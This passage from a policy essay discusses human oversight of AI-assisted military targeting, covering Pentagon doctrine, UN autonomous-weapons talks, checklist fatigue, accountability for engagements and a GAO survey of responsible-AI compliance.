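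American targeting doctrine may be moving towards this kind of command before the safeguards exist. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. A person monitoring an attack has to notice a mistake and intervene in time. This is harder than refusing approval, because the attack goes ahead if the person does nothing.

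Diplomats have not settled on a standard either. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Hepworth and colleagues note. Forty-two states supported the older phrase in a joint statement in September 2025, but Australia was not among them. By late 2026 the talks had not produced a treaty. Because the talks are about weapons, a treaty might not cover software that only advises. Governments discuss such software mainly in separate UN talks on military AI, such as those in Geneva in June.

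### When the checklist becomes the rubber stamp

A commander who acknowledges the same four items forty times a night will probably stop paying attention to them. The checklist then becomes a rubber stamp itself, perhaps a worse one, because a completed form makes a careless decision look careful. The Cove similarly warns that an armed force can get the procedure right and still fail to ask whether the officer was thinking clearly.

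People can complete a check without thinking if the answer is on their screen. Hearing a score of 0.94 read aloud, for example, does not test whether it is right. This is much less of a problem when the check requires a fact from somewhere else. An officer cannot write down the date of the latest picture, or the name of someone outside the targeting staff who knows the address, just by agreeing with the software. The officer could invent an answer, but investigators can prove a deliberate lie far more easily than inattention. A short list of questions that require outside facts is better than a long list of acknowledgements. Exercises with planted errors would show whether officers are still paying attention.

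Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon designate one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and that people carefully review every target at each stage. Naming a person helps only if that person can stop the attack. Otherwise the armed force has only chosen in advance whom to blame, and that person is what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

It also matters which decisions people have to sign for. Hegseth's counter-drone memo requires anyone who rejects a request to give a signed explanation. The memo covers equipment approvals, where delay can lead to deaths, and does not apply to targets. A similar rule in a targeting headquarters would make it easier to approve a target than to reject one. A commander who approves a target despite a warning should have to explain that decision at least as fully as one who rejects the target.

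An armed force can review targets carefully at every stage if it wants to. Three five-minute reviews of each of 1,000 targets take 250 hours, or a day's work for 21 people on 12-hour shifts. Finding qualified people may be harder than funding them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches those principles had permission to hire ten people but had only three in February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to get more.
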